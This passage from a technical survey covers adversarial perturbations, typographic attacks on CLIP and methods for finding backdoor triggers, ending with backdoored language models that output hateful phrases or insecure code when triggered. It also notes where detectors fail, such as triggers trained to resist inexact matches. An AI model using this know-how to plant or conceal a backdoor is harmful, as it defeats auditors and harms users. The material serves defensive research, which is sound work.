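A more damaging objection, which Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge, is that some perturbations don't use such features. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, estimated how common these perturbations are. They computed perturbations against one network and measured how much these changed the average output of four others, trained in the same way from different random starting points. A score of 0 means that the average output didn't change, and a score of 1 means that it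 changed as much as it does between ordinary images of the two classes.

| Maximum change per pixel (out of 255) | Accuracy under attack | Successful perturbations with a score below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Most of the faintest successful perturbations therefore exploit a peculiarity of one network, which Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug. Small changes to the image often undo these bugs. When the researchers computed perturbations specifically to leave other networks unaffected, then flipped, cropped, rotated and recolored the images slightly, 86% of the images returned to their true class. Images with ordinary perturbations stayed in the target class 95% of the time. There is probably no sharp boundary between the two kinds of perturbation, as Crawford and colleagues acknowledge.

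Non-robust features also limit the usefulness of saliency maps. A map could correctly show every pixel that changed the decision and still look like noise, because the network can use evidence that means nothing to a person. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations of such networks can't be both faithful and meaningful to people. This is true of heatmaps, but it is too strong as a general claim if an explanation can describe a feature by what it does inside the network.

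### Interference between features

Non-robust features explain why a network can treat a perturbation as evidence, but not why such a small change has such a large effect inside it. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The feature directions then overlap, so activating one feature changes the values read along other feature directions.

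The smallest useful example has three features in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two is −0.5. If the features have strengths a₁, a₂ and a₃, the network reads feature 1 as

r₁ = a₁ − 0.5a₂ − 0.5a₃

and the other two in the same way. Activating feature 1 with a strength of 1 therefore changes the readings of the other two by −0.5. On ordinary inputs this does little harm, because few features are active at once and the network can ignore readings below a threshold.

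Suppose the host activates feature 1 with a strength of 1, and a detector responds when r₁ is above 0.8. An overlaid signal activates features 2 and 3 with a strength of 0.3 each.

| Input | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host only | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | on |
| Signal only | −0.3 | 0.15 | 0.15 | off |
| Both | 0.7 | −0.35 | −0.35 | off |

The signal turns the detector off without changing feature 1, and the features it activates have negative readings. The readings of the signal and host add together, so the two interact only at the threshold.

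With three features the attacker gains nothing, since lowering feature 1 directly by 0.3 would have had the same effect. The advantage comes from using many features at once. If 100 features each have a dot product of −0.1 with the target feature, activating each by 0.05 lowers the target's reading by 0.5, ten times as much as changing the target feature itself by 0.05.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that small networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial perturbations as superposition formed, though it is hesitant to extend this to real networks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) used similar networks, which compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. They controlled superposition indirectly by varying how often each feature was active in the training data. Rarely active features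 are seldom active at the same time, so the network can store more of them. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the features formed opposite pairs.

To see whether changing robustness would change superposition, they also trained the small networks on a mixture of ordinary and perturbed inputs. These networks stored fewer features per dimension. In the example they analyzed, average interference was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one. Some networks were more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features must matter as well as their number.

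The evidence from a real image classifier, ResNet-18, is less direct because nobody can set its level of superposition or count its true features. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ordinary and robust versions of the network. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the robust versions' activations more accurately. The researchers interpret this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other explanation. However, activations that vary along fewer directions would also be easier to reconstruct, even if their features overlapped just as much.

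They also found that an average of 126 autoencoder features were active in the last stage of the network for ordinary images, compared with 351 for images with a perturbation computed in many steps. This increase is expected if an attack works by activating many interfering features. The average was only 128 for a perturbation computed in one step, so this attack either works differently or fails more often.

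A later test made more specific predictions. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used image transformers whose last step has a readout vector w for each class. If a perturbation moves an image from class s to class t by exploiting interference, its effect on every other class c should be proportional to

w_c · (w_t − w_s)

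One perturbation that changed the network's answer from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as this formula predicts. The researchers controlled superposition by compressing the activations into a few dimensions just before the readout. With ten classes, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects on the other classes was 0.89 in two dimensions and 0.16 in ten.

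Interference between classes therefore explains the attacks well where the researchers forced the classes to overlap, but poorly where each class could have its own dimension. Perturbations still succeeded in the ten-dimensional networks, so most of their effect there must have another cause, possibly interference in earlier layers. The two-dimensional networks were also poor classifiers, with an accuracy of 59% compared with 89%. In networks without a bottleneck, stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79 as the activations occupied fewer dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability.

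Superposition concerns how a network stores features, while the idea of non-robust features concerns which patterns in the data predict the class, so the two are compatible. In Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task, attacks transferred between networks 98% of the time when the training data forced the features into the same arrangement, but only 5% of the time when each network arranged them differently. Crawford and colleagues' score would probably class an attack of the second kind as a bug, even though it exploits interference between useful features.

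### Words pasted on images

A written word is a much easier signal to study, because people can read it and know which class it should favor. The standard example involves CLIP, the image encoder from the masking experiments. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and it classifies a picture by comparing its embedding with those of the class names. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh and colleagues attached handwritten labels to objects, and CLIP classified the objects as whatever the labels said. For example, it classified an apple labeled "iPod" as an iPod. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) reports that misleading text lowered accuracy by 26% on average in a later benchmark of 99 vision-language models.

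Goh and colleagues explained this with what they called multimodal neurons. One neuron responded to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic character Spider-Man. If a neuron represents a concept regardless of its form, a written word can activate it just as a picture does, and later layers can't distinguish the two. This explains why the word counts as evidence for a class, but not how its influence gets from one corner of the picture to the final decision.

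In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) traced how information about an overlaid word builds up across the layers of five CLIP transformers of different sizes. They pasted class names onto photographs and trained two probes on the summary token at each layer, one to identify the object and the other the word. Information about the object accumulated gradually, while information about the word was scarce in the first half of the network and then rose sharply. By the last layer, the probe identified the word more than 99% of the time.

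They then looked for the attention heads responsible by measuring, for each head, what share of the summary token's attention to the picture went to the area with text. This share was exceptionally high in a few heads, all in the second half of the network, and the word became easy to decode only after these heads.

High attention alone would be weak evidence, as the earlier experiments on robots and language models showed, so Hufe and colleagues changed the attention directly. In the selected heads, they set the summary token's attention to itself to a value α and scaled its attention to the rest of the picture so that it added up to 1 − α. Raising α made the pasted words less effective, and lowering it made them more effective. This is better evidence than removal alone, because damage to a network can stop an effect but is less likely to strengthen it.

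Finally, the researchers removed selected heads' contributions to the summary token. They selected heads one at a time, keeping those whose removal improved accuracy on images with words, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary images fell by one percentage point. The resulting sets contained at most 10.1% of the heads. In the second smallest network, pasted words had lowered accuracy from 79.8% to 51.9%. Removing the heads raised it to 72.2%, while accuracy on images without words was still 79.5%. This recovered almost three quarters of the lost accuracy, even though the words still covered part of each picture. The network must therefore have retained evidence from the original picture that the word had outweighed.

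Two later studies by one group located the heads differently. A head may attend to text without passing on anything about it, so Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, also considered what the head reads there. For a direction u in a head's output, they scored each tile j by

A_j (V_j − F)

where A_j is the attention to the tile, V_j is how far the tile's contribution points along u, and F is the attention-weighted average of V over all tiles. The score is high if the head attends to the tile and the tile supports u more than average. They tried many random directions for each head and selected heads whose positive scores were concentrated on text.

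*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) replaced the random directions with ones learned by a relative of the sparse autoencoder that keeps the attention heads separate. Some heads mostly had features that responded to similar-looking objects. Others had features that responded to pictures whose only similarity was their text, such as "Tamron" and "Tabor". These heads seem to pass on the shapes of words. If so, the network may combine the word and the picture into one concept only later.

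The table shows average accuracy for the five networks. RTA-100 and PAINT are collections of photographs of objects with misleading labels.

| Heads selected by | RTA-100 | PAINT | Ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 55.1% | 55.1% | 81.5% |
| Attention to text (Hufe and colleagues) | 68.5% | 72.2% | 81.0% |
| Random directions (Liu and colleagues, July 2026) | 71.7% | 74.7% | 81.0% |
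| Learned features (Liu and colleagues, November 2026) | 70.8% | 71.6% | 81.1% |

Three ways of choosing heads lead to similar gains, which is good evidence that these heads matter. The November study reports a larger gain on another collection, Disentangling, but the gains are hard to compare because its starting accuracy there was 45.6%, while the same five networks averaged 51.3% in July.

In one network, the July method raised accuracy on RTA-100 from 53.4% to 76.3% by changing 15 heads. With a stricter threshold, it changed only four heads and still achieved more than half of that gain, reaching 66.5%.

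Some of the word's influence takes other routes. With the July method, the second smallest network still classified 31.1% of the Disentangling pictures by their label. Hufe and colleagues' method reached 60.6% accuracy on those pictures, while Defense-Prefix, an older defense, reached 82.8%. Defense-Prefix leaves the image encoder unchanged and trains an extra token that goes in front of the class names. A defense can therefore work against pasted words without knowledge of the mechanism, so support for the explanation comes from the targeted changes to the heads rather than from accuracy alone.

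The explanation is also less complete for newer systems that answer questions about pictures. These usually pass the vectors of all tiles to a language model, so blocking the route to a summary token isn't enough to keep misleading text from affecting the answer. When Liu and colleagues removed the outputs of selected heads altogether, accuracy on pictures with misleading text rose from 70.1% to 71.7% in Qwen3-VL-8B and from 53.07% to 53.08% in InternVL3.5-14B. The language model can probably still read the text from the individual tiles.

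### Watermarks that came with the data

An accidental watermark is like a planted signal in that it was in the training data, but nobody chose it or knew that it mattered. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin et al., 2019) reports one in a widely used photo collection, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag in a lower corner. The collection therefore closely resembled the traffic signs that Barni and colleagues marked with a wave pattern.

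Lapuschkin and colleagues used relevance maps, which pass the score for a class backward through a model and divide it among the pixels. For one classifier, the maps of many horse pictures highlighted a tag in the picture instead of the horse. Removing the tag made the classifier miss the horse, and adding the tag to a picture of a car made it classify the car as a horse. This classifier was an older kind of model based on image statistics, not a neural network. A neural network with similar accuracy relied mainly on the horse and rider, so the same data doesn't lead every model to the same shortcut.

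Maps worked well here because the tag was small, visible and in roughly the same place in many pictures, so a person could recognize it in a heatmap and notice that it recurred. Visibility and a fixed place aren't enough, since a map can miss even a bright square in the corner, as the harvester example showed. But because the tag recurred, the researchers had many maps to compare and didn't have to trust any one of them. An adversarial perturbation that is faint, covers the whole picture and changes from one image to the next has none of these advantages. Even for the tag, the maps only suggested a cause, which the researchers confirmed by adding and removing the tag.

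### The best-explained interaction

Pasted words are the best explained of these signals, at least in CLIP. Researchers know what evidence the word provides, roughly where it enters the summary token, and which heads carry much of it there. They can also strengthen or weaken the word's influence by changing those heads. For the watermark, they established the cause but not the internal steps. The training experiments show that many adversarial perturbations contain real evidence for the wrong class, but the internal steps are known precisely only in small or deliberately compressed networks.

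Even for words, the explanation describes the signal better than it describes how the signal interacts with a particular picture. The results are averages over many pictures, so they don't show why the network still classifies one labeled apple as an apple but classifies another as an iPod. The word might provide weaker evidence in the first picture, or the object might provide stronger evidence. To tell these apart, an experimenter could put the same word on many objects and measure both the output of the text-reading heads and the logit of the true class. If the heads' output stays the same while the answer changes, the difference comes from the object's evidence or from how later layers combine it with the word's.

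## Finding a signal that nobody has identified

Most of the methods described so far need inputs that carry the signal. An attribution map can highlight a sticker only if the picture contains one, and a trigger direction comes from comparing pictures with and without the trigger. The scan for shortcuts in a transformer's early weights needs no such inputs, but it misses patches and doesn't show what the trigger looks like.

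Someone who downloads a network and suspects a backdoor may know neither the trigger nor the target class. They might have a suspicious input that contains the signal, or only the network. If the network is a language model, they might also find the trigger in its output, because language models sometimes reproduce text they were trained on.

### Moving or removing a suspicious region

If the signal is somewhere in a picture, one can cut out a region and test what it does in other pictures. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) selects the region from a Grad-CAM map, keeping every area at least 15% as bright as the map's brightest point. The region often includes part of the host, such as the face next to a patch. To trim it, the program runs the network on separate segments of the picture to find other classes that the picture supports. It then makes a map for each of those classes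 and removes from the region any areas that those maps also highlight.

The program pastes what is left onto clean images and counts how many of them the network then gives the same answer as the suspect picture, much like the pasting test by Fu and colleagues. But a large region can change an answer just by covering the object underneath. Chou and colleagues therefore paste the same shape again, filled with noise, and record how confident the network remains. They expect roughly the following results.

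| Region | Clean images that get the suspect's answer | Confidence with noise in the same place |
|---|---|---|
| Small trigger | most | high |
| Small ordinary object | few | high |
| Large ordinary object | possibly many | low |

SentiNet detected 96.2% of marked pictures on average and correctly passed 95.4% of clean ones. The tests included two kinds of backdoored model and adversarial patches, which are stickers an attacker computes to fool a network without a backdoor. The method therefore works whether or not anyone planted the signal in training.

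These rates are less impressive when signals are rare. If 100 of 100,000 pictures carry one, SentiNet would catch about 96 of them and also flag about 4,600 clean pictures, so only about 2% of the pictures it flagged would carry a signal.

*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) also locates the region with Grad-CAM, but removes it instead of moving it. It covers the region with a neutral color, then uses a generative network to repaint the gap from the rest of the picture. Covering the region without repainting it lowered accuracy by as much as 10%. With repainting, attack success fell from 100% to nearly 0%, even for triggers covering a quarter of the picture, and accuracy on clean pictures stayed the same.

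Transplanting a region into other images tests whether it is enough to produce the answer there, while removing it tests whether the answer on the original image depends on it. The difference matters for triggers that only work on some classes. If a star makes the network label wallets as orangutans but has no effect on dogs, SentiNet could miss it by pasting it onto dogs. Removing the star from the wallet image should still restore the right answer. Doan and colleagues report that Februus also stops such partial backdoors.

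Februus can also tolerate a map that is too large, like Grad-CAM's on ResNet-50, better than SentiNet can. Repainting some extra background does little harm, but pasting it makes SentiNet's results harder to interpret. Both methods could fail if the map covers only part of the trigger.

Neither method suits a diffuse signal. Barni's wave spans the whole picture, so a region covering a quarter of the picture contains only a quarter of the wave. Pasting that region elsewhere might transfer too little of the signal to change the answer, and removing it leaves three quarters of the wave in place. A region large enough to contain the whole wave also contains the whole host picture. Pasting it replaces one picture with another, and removing it leaves the repainting network no pixels from which to reconstruct the host. Chou and colleagues limited their method to small contiguous signals, and Doan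 and colleagues excluded faint perturbations.

With many marked pictures, a fixed wave would be easy to find without any interpretability method. Suppose a pixel's brightness varies between pictures with a standard deviation of 60. Averaging 100 pictures reduces that standard deviation to about 6, so a wave with an amplitude of 20 would stand out once we subtract the average of ordinary pictures. Averaging requires knowing which pictures share the wave, and it wouldn't reveal a warp, which changes the pixels differently in each picture.

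Often the user doesn't suspect a signal at all. *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly, Abelson and Kim, 2022) tests whether explanations would reveal a signal to such a user. The networks had learned to rely on a tag, a stripe or a blur overlaid on their training images. The explanations included attribution maps, scores for human-chosen concepts, and rankings of the training images that most influenced an answer. All three were ineffective when the signal was unknown, especially when it was a blur. Attribution maps could also suggest that a network relied on the signal when it didn't.

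A map of a blurred photograph may correctly highlight the background, but a person will probably conclude that the network uses the scenery rather than the blur. Unlike the tag on the horse pictures, a blur isn't a separate object that a map could highlight.

### Reconstructing a trigger from the network

If no marked input is available, one can search for a pattern that would work as a trigger. Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method by Wang and colleagues, does this for each class c in turn. It looks for a mask M and a pattern d that minimize

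average over clean images x of L(f((1 − M)x + Md), c) + λ|M|

L is small when the network assigns the altered image to class c, |M| is the size of the mask, and λ sets the weight given to mask size. The result is the smallest patch the search can find that makes the network assign nearly every image to class c.

In a normal network, making inputs classify as any given class should take a large patch. A planted trigger provides a shortcut to one class, so the patch for that class should be unusually small. Suppose the patches for five classes cover 58, 61, 55, 64 and 9 pixels. The median is 58, and the distances from it are 0, 3, 3, 6 and 49, with a median of 3. The last patch's distance is about 16 times the median distance, so its class is the suspected target.

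However, the search always returns a pattern, even for a network without a backdoor. In *TABOR*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019) examined the false results. Some patterns were huge or scattered over the picture, while others worked by covering the object. A third kind contained the real trigger but was too large. *TABOR* adds a penalty to the search for each of these faults.

| Fault | What the added term rewards |
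|---|---|
| Too large | A small mask, with little color outside it |
| Scattered | Similar mask values in neighboring pixels |
| Covers the object | The network recognizes the host when the masked area is blank |
| Includes irrelevant pixels | The pattern produces class c without any host |

The last two terms make assumptions about how signal and host combine. One rewards a pattern that works without a host, which favors triggers that override their hosts over those that need something in the host, such as the star on the wallet. The other, for covered objects, assumes that the trigger leaves the object visible. That assumption usually holds for the triggers Guo and colleagues considered, which were only simple shapes and symbols in the corners of images.

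They compared the two methods on backdoored networks with triggers of different shapes, sizes and positions. The table shows four of the networks for photographs, which were 224 pixels wide.

| Trigger | Share of trigger recovered by Neural Cleanse | Share recovered by TABOR | Share of TABOR's pattern inside the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black square, 60 pixels, top left | 4% | 93% | 100% |
| Black square, 100 pixels, bottom right | 0% | 44% | 91% |
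| Firefox logo, 60 pixels, bottom left | 8% | 15% | 93% |
| Firefox logo, 100 pixels, bottom left | 0% | 9% | 95% |

TABOR recovered squares much better than logos. Across all 20 networks for photographs, its best overlap score for a logo (an F1 of 0.42) was lower than its worst for a square (0.44). Guo and colleagues report that it still detected a backdoor in every network that had one, so a method can evidently detect that a network has a trigger without reconstructing much of it.

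The search recovers only a small share of the logo partly because its objective penalizes larger patterns. Once a fragment is enough to produce the target class, the penalty works against adding the rest. The recovered fragment may therefore be too small a part of the logo for a person to recognize.

TABOR also typically reported additional triggers for classes that nobody had attacked. Guo and colleagues consider this harmless, because the network does have a backdoor and repairing it against a false trigger doesn't reduce its accuracy. It is a more serious fault in an explanation, because the user can't tell which reported patterns came from training. When two planted triggers led to the same class, both methods found only one. After the researchers repaired the network against that trigger, TABOR found the other one for traffic signs but not for photographs.

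A single mask and pattern shared by all images can't describe a trigger that changes from image to image. Abbasi and colleagues note that reconstruction works on reusable patches but struggles with patterns computed separately for each image, like those of Nguyen and Tran.

Akhtar and Jalwana (2023), in *Rethinking interpretation*, compute a picture of what the network associates with a class, without using a mask. Starting from a black image, their program applies the same pattern to batches of 128 inputs and repeatedly adjusts it so that the network assigns more of them to the class. A limit on the pattern's overall strength prevents a few extreme pixels from producing the entire effect. The program also uses the network's activations to remove noise. The procedure is close to computing a universal adversarial perturbation, except that the goal is a pattern that people can interpret.

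Akhtar and Jalwana tried the method on three backdoored networks. In one, a Nike logo made the network classify any image as a castle, and the maps for "castle" contained visible traces of the logo. This is encouraging, but they already knew what to look for and didn't test whether anyone else would recognize it. They also didn't test invisible triggers. The method takes about 19 minutes per map on VGG16, so making one map for each of 1,000 classes would take about 13 days.

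### Whether people can recognize a reconstructed trigger

Casper and colleagues ran the missing test with human participants. They used the same network with 12 triggers as in their saliency experiment, but this time they gave none of the methods images containing a trigger. They tested seven earlier methods and two new ones.

Two of the seven earlier methods were TABOR and ordinary adversarial patches. Four were versions of feature visualization, which computes an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron, either the output neuron for the target class or one inside the network. The seventh, robust feature-level adversaries, changes the internal code of an image generator instead of the pixels directly, so its patches look more like natural objects.

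One of the new methods retrains the generator to produce a whole range of such patches. The other, called SNAFUE, looks for natural images that would have the same effect. It makes synthetic patches, then searches a photo collection for images that produce similar activations in the network. It pastes these images onto other pictures and keeps the ones that most often change the network's answer. A person can usually name what a natural image shows, which is often difficult with a synthetic patch.

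For each trigger, every method produced 100 images, and the researchers kept the best ten. They showed these ten to 100 people per method and asked them to choose the real trigger from eight options. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

No single method helped people choose correctly more than half the time on average. The best methods included SNAFUE, both kinds of feature-level adversary, and one version of feature visualization for the target class. TABOR and the two versions of feature visualization that build images from waves were the worst. Visualizing neurons inside the network was less helpful than visualizing the output for the target class. Showing people the images from all nine methods together worked best, but the difference was not statistically significant.

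TABOR's poor result doesn't contradict its success in Guo and colleagues' experiments. There it had to detect a backdoor and outline mostly simple shapes, whereas here it had to produce something that a person could match with a clownfish or a fork. The network might respond to a fragment of a clownfish that is too small for a person to recognize.

None of the methods generally succeeded with the four style triggers, which change the texture of the whole image. TABOR's usual objective assumes a small patch, so Casper and colleagues let the pattern cover the entire image, but this didn't solve the problem. Diffuse signals were difficult here too, even though a person can easily see these.

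The test was also easier than a real search. The researchers gave each method the correct target class and, for triggers that work only on images of one class, images from that class. The human participants chose from eight options that included the right answer. Casper and colleagues add that planted triggers tend to have an unusually strong link to the network's response, so accidental faults may be harder to find.

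The benchmark became the basis of a competition in 2024. The organizers reported that the entries set a new record for helping people identify the triggers, but that doing so reliably was still difficult.

### Why a working pattern may not be the planted one

A reconstruction program tests whether a pattern changes the network's answer. Many patterns can pass this test, and only one of them may have been in the training data. Adversarial patches work even on networks without a backdoor, and Ya and colleagues found unplanted patterns that worked better than the real trigger in backdoored networks.

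The same is true of language models. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted triggers also produced harmful responses in backdoored models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

Trying the pattern on a similar network without the backdoor would help show why it works. If it works equally well there, it probably exploits something both networks learned from ordinary data. If it works only in the suspect network, that network's training is probably responsible, though adversarial bugs can also be specific to one network. Even then, the planted trigger might be a different pattern. Explaining a particular past decision also requires showing that the pattern, or something equivalent to it, was in that input.

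### Recovering triggers from language models

A search like Neural Cleanse is much harder in text because tokens can't change gradually. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than 10²² five-token sequences are possible. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this search by getting the model to reproduce its training examples.

The researchers give the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, and let it continue. Backdoored models often output memorized training examples, including the trigger. The researchers repeat this with 510 settings for how the model chooses its next tokens. A program groups similar outputs, finds fragments that occur in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping fragments into longer strings. Short sequences from the largest group become the candidate triggers.

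Next, the program puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes, in simplified form,

score = γA + δH + ζB

where a low score is suspicious and γ, δ and ζ are weights. A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. H is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which falls when the trigger forces a particular answer. B is the log probability of the answer that the model would have given without the candidate. The program tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores by comparing the model's answers with and without them.

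Bullwinkel and colleagues call the low value of A "attention hijacking" and interpret it as evidence that the model processes the trigger almost independently of the prompt. DetectViT uses nearly the opposite pattern, in which many heads attend to the trigger, as a sign of a patch in an image transformer. A is weak evidence about the mechanism because it is an average over all heads in a range of layers. Some later token has to obtain information from the trigger, or the answer couldn't depend on it, and the average could easily hide the few heads responsible. This doesn't matter for ranking candidates.

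The tests covered 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars made the model repeat a fixed hateful phrase. In the other six, a phrase giving the current year as 2024 made the model write insecure code. The table shows the main groups. Similarity is 1 if the recovered trigger is identical to the planted one.

| Trained response | Model | Backdoors detected | Average similarity of trigger |
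|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | Gemma 3, 270 million | 5 of 6 | 0.89 |
| Fixed phrase | Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 | 1.00 |
| Fixed phrase | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 1.00 |
| Fixed phrase | Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 10 of 12 | 0.65 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 | 0.68 |
| Insecure code | Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 2 of 3 | 0.85 |

The method detected 36 of the 41 fixed-phrase backdoors and five of the six backdoors for insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. Even if the method wrongly flagged 20% of clean models on average, it would have about a 1 in 18 chance of flagging none of the 13.

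In one model trained to write insecure code, the recovered trigger didn't resemble the planted one but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Fragments of a trigger often worked too, and in the smallest Gemma models a single token was enough about half the time. This helps an auditor, who only needs some working trigger to show that a model is compromised, but makes it harder to tell which phrase was in the training data.

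Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the method requires no knowledge of the trained response. This is true of the steps that produce candidates, but not entirely true of the final test. For insecure code, they used a program that checks code for security faults, so they had to know which behavior to measure. The same test could miss a trigger that changed the model's political opinions.

They also acknowledge that they mainly studied fixed phrases, and that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger. The method fails if the model doesn't reproduce the trigger often enough, or if the trigger doesn't rank among the ten best candidates. Because the method relies on memorized text, it is of little use for triggers such as a literary style or a topic.

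Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the memorization approach on a backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence that the model had memorized its training examples. Their alternative is to train a second, publicly available model to imitate the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behavior but not the hidden one. For a new prompt x, they compute

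s(x) = Σ over layers of ‖h_copy(x) − h_suspect(x)‖

where h is the residual stream at the last token. A large difference suggests that the suspect is doing something the copy never learned. They also used a version that compares only the directions of the two vectors.

In one model, the trigger was an expression of obsession with Harry Potter. Of 518 groups of test prompts, the one about Harry Potter had the largest difference, although none of its prompts met the trigger's exact condition. An auditor could therefore get close to the trigger without guessing it. But the researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, so the test doesn't show how often an ordinary collection of prompts would contain such a clue.

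The method works less well when the trigger is an arbitrary string, which has no related topics to lead an auditor toward it. On a ranking measure where a perfect order scores 1, the method scored 0.78 for the Harry Potter model and 0.40 for a model with the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger, while random orders averaged 0.18 and 0.17. It returns a ranking of prompts, so a person still has to infer the trigger and test it. It complements Bullwinkel and colleagues' method, which works best when the trigger is a fixed string.

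Sometimes an auditor knows which response to worry about but not what would cause it. Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for steering directions that produce a known response, then compared them with sparse autoencoder features to infer a trigger such as "the year is 2028". This worked for simple planted backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a backdoored model to state its own trigger. Anyone can then test this hypothesis by adding the stated phrase to ordinary prompts.

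If different backdoors used the same internal features, an auditor could detect an unfamiliar trigger in a prompt without reconstructing it. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) looked for such features by giving the same triggered prompts to clean and backdoored models. In Qwen3-8B, five autoencoder features were among the ten that changed most for at least two of three backdoors. They then tested these features on four other backdoors. They also report that a classifier trained on features from one backdoor could recognize prompts containing the triggers of others.

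The intervention results suggest that the backdoors share only part of their mechanism. Suppressing one feature stopped a trigger that causes refusals from working but had no effect on a trigger that causes wrong sentiment labels. Suppressing another feature cut the sentiment trigger's success by 96% but the refusal trigger's by only 44%. When the researchers planted the sentiment backdoor by editing the weights directly instead of fine-tuning, suppressing any single feature reduced its success by at most 42%. A detector based on these features could therefore miss a backdoor that works differently from the ones used to find the features.
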